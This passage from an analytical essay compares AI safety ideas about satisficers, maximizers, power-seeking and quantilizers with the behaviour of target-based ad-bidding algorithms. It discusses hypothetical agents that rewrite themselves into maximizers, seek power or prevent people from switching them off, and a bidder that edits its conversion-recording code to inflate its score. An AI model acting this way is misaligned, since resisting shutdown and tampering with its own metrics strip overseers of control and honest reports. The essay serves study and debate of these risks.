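4. Unless its designers manage to rule out every version of this move, we should therefore assume that a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer.

Several commenters objected, and one asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its threshold would change anything. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not. His answer shows that a satisficer could accept the change, but not that it would prefer it. If both options are good enough, the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties or which option it considers first, as another commenter pointed out. The third premise therefore needs the extra assumption that the agent favours easy options or finds them sooner.

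A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally has a threshold of nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, or ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect exactly nine, so she can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer.

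Sally's problem arises because she decides one step at a time. If she could commit in advance to a whole strategy, she would choose to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. In this case she would act like a maximizer. But where several strategies met her threshold, she could still take any of them.

Another commenter thought Armstrong had created the problem by leaving contentment out of the utility function. If the function stopped rising at nine, the commenter argued, the agent would have no desire to become an unbounded maximizer. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their remaining disagreement was about words. Someone else suggested penalizing the agent for making more than nine, but the reply was that it might then take over the universe to check that there were exactly nine.

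A target-based bidder already maximizes conversions and cannot rewrite itself, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument would apply to a satisficing bidder that could choose its own software.

### Do satisficers seek power?

In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a satisficer can be dangerous even if it remains a satisficer. His satisficer chooses at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The agent can already reach one, but it can reach the other two only after gaining power, for example by acquiring resources or preventing people from switching it off.

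Suppose two of three outcomes require power, the outcomes are scored 10, 3 and 1 in some order, and the threshold is 8. Only the outcome scored 10 is satisfactory, and it requires power in four of the six possible orders. If nine outcomes in ten required power, the satisfactory outcome would require it in nine orders in ten. A lower threshold makes more outcomes satisfactory, but most of those require power too. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended this reasoning to many kinds of decision-maker, from optimal to random, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

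The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this style of argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), mainly targeting two earlier theorems, one by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but says it doesn't follow that agents would pursue it whatever else they had to sacrifice, let alone that they would disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

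He also objects to counting goals as though designers chose them without judgement. A passer-by, for example, could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the moral values of these acts were shuffled, most of the resulting orders would rank a harmful act highest, but that is very little evidence of what a decent passer-by will do.

Turner and colleagues concluded that most agents would avoid being switched off, because an agent that is off has no further options. Thorstad's "Dreamland" example replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. If that conclusion is absurd, the counting argument is a poor guide to behaviour, and if it is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

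The objection about designers also applies to the satisficer version, which counts assignments in the same way. Turner is still right that a low threshold doesn't by itself keep an agent's methods modest. A person who wants only a modest house, but will use any means to get it, may still rob a bank.

The designers of an ad bidder have already chosen its goal, so we can ask directly what limits the bidder instead of counting possible goals.

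### Four kinds of limit

A designer can limit how much an agent tries to achieve, what resources it may use, what it may pay per unit, or what actions it can take. Only the first of these limits bounds the agent's ambition.

| What is limited | AI safety proposal | Target-based bidder | Effect of relaxing the bidder's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount wanted | Threshold satisficer, bounded utility | No limit | None to relax |
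| Resources | Caps on time and resource use | A budget set by the advertiser | From $2,000 to $4,000: 267 conversions become 400 |
| Price per unit | None of those above | A target for the average price | From $10 to $12: 400 conversions become 500 |
| Actions | Quantilizer, which makes unusual actions rare | Bids only | With a better website: 400 conversions become 1,000 |

The budget row assumes a $10 target that works as a cap, and the rows below it assume an ample budget.

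Redwood Research's comparison with hunger suggests a test of whether the bidder seeks only a limited number of conversions. Someone who has just had a free meal buys less food, but the bidder in the example market buys more conversions if it gets 100 free. The free conversions lower its average cost just enough for it to buy the last hundred at $20 each, so it ends up with 600 conversions for $6,000.

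One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested capping agents' time and resources to limit the damage a badly behaved one could do. A budget does this for a bidder, but the advertiser sets it from outside, so it doesn't show whether the bidder's own objective is bounded.

Extra budget does become less valuable to a cap bidder as its budget grows. Suppose it can have $2,000 for certain, or toss a coin for $4,000 or nothing. The $2,000 buys 267 conversions, while the coin toss brings an average of 200, so the bidder does better with the certain $2,000, as one of Forethought's risk-averse AIs might. But the bidder's diminishing returns come from the market, where it buys the cheapest conversions first. If every conversion cost $9, the two choices would be equally good. They are equally good for a strict set-point bidder in the example market, which gets 200 conversions for $2,000 and 400 for $4,000.

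A limit on average price can make an agent thrifty without bounding its ambition, because total spending can still grow with the market.

The bidder's only action is to set bids. Suppose it could also redesign the shop's website, and a better design doubled the share of clicks that convert. Clicks would cost the same, so 200 conversions would be available at each of $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10. The bidder could buy all 1,000 for $6,000, an average of $6 each.

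If the bidder's objective is the number of *recorded* conversions and it could edit the code that records them, it might also count every visit to the website as a sale, which the owner would hate. Its score and slack would rise, though the shop had sold nothing extra. AI safety researchers worry about this kind of shortcut, and the bidder's objective does nothing to discourage it. The bidder doesn't take the shortcut because it can't edit the code.

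A quantilizer also restricts actions, but by making unusual plans unlikely. The set-point bidder that enters a random half of the auctions is a little like a quantilizer, but its randomness only brings the average price up to the target and doesn't make any plan safer.

### Cases where the bidder stops

Each of the following bidders stops buying, or never starts.

Google's advice comes close to the case of an unlimited budget. Google tells advertisers who want the most volume at their target to provide a "budget buffer". It also describes "demand-led budgeting", in which an advertiser sets a higher daily budget without expecting to spend it all. Google says spending may then vary from day to day to capture additional "profitable scale", for example when demand increases. The budget still applies, but on most days only the target limits spending.

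With a $10 target and a budget of $10,000, the bidder in the example market spends $4,000, or $8,000 if the market doubles. The advertiser would have to tighten the target to reduce spending without changing the budget. At $8, the bidder would buy 300 conversions for $2,400 in the original market. An advertiser who follows Google's advice relies on the target to control spending, but also agrees in advance to spend more whenever the market offers more conversions at that price.

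A target can be too strict to allow any purchase. If the target is $3 and the cheapest conversions cost $4, the bidder buys nothing. Its score is then zero, the lowest possible, even though buying nothing makes it look as modest as an agent can be. If it got one free conversion, it would have $3 of slack and could buy three more at $4 each, for an average of $3. One of Simon's satisficers would respond to repeated failure by lowering its aspiration level, but the bidder can't change its target.

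The earlier bidder with a $13 target bought every available conversion, at an average of $12. A bigger budget or a looser target would gain it nothing, so for the moment it behaves exactly like a satisficer. But it stopped only because the supply ran out. It still has $500 of slack under its target, so if 100 more conversions came on sale at $25 each, it would buy 41 of them.

Suppose we keep the $10 target but change the objective so that conversions above 400 count for nothing. If the bidder also knows exactly how many conversions it will get, it has bounded ambition. It buys 400 for $4,000, and free conversions, extra money or lower prices would not improve its score. If another 100 conversions became available at $4 each, it could get its 400 for $2,800, but spending $4,000 would score the same.

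The fixed-volume bidder from the earlier comparison differs because it still gains from a lower price. It can fully achieve its goal only by getting all 400 for free. So a ceiling on volume bounds an agent's whole ambition only if the agent doesn't care about cost.

### Leaving money unspent

Someone might still say that the ordinary target-CPA bidder has bounded ambition. With a $10,000 budget and a $10 target, it leaves $6,000 unspent, which an agent with unlimited ambition supposedly wouldn't do. Another $10,000 wouldn't change what it buys, and a bounded-ambition agent is supposed to be one that gains nothing from further resources. If every price in the market rose by $4, the target-CPA bidder would cut its purchases to 200 conversions for $2,000, while a Maximize conversions bidder with the same budget would buy all 500 for $8,000.

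The argument is right about the budget, but this bidder is limited by a lack of slack in its CPA target. In the original market, adding $1,000 to its budget changes nothing, whereas taking $1,000 off its bill lets it buy the last hundred conversions. It then has 500 conversions for a net cost of $5,000, an average of $10. The bidder with a ceiling of 400 conversions would gain nothing from either change.

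The target limits the total bill to $10 for each available conversion, or $5,000 if 500 are on sale. An advertiser who cares only about the size of the bill may find this limit good enough. But the limit rises with either the target or the supply of conversions. If the last hundred conversions fell in price from $20 to $10, the bidder would buy them all and spend $1,000 of the money it had left.
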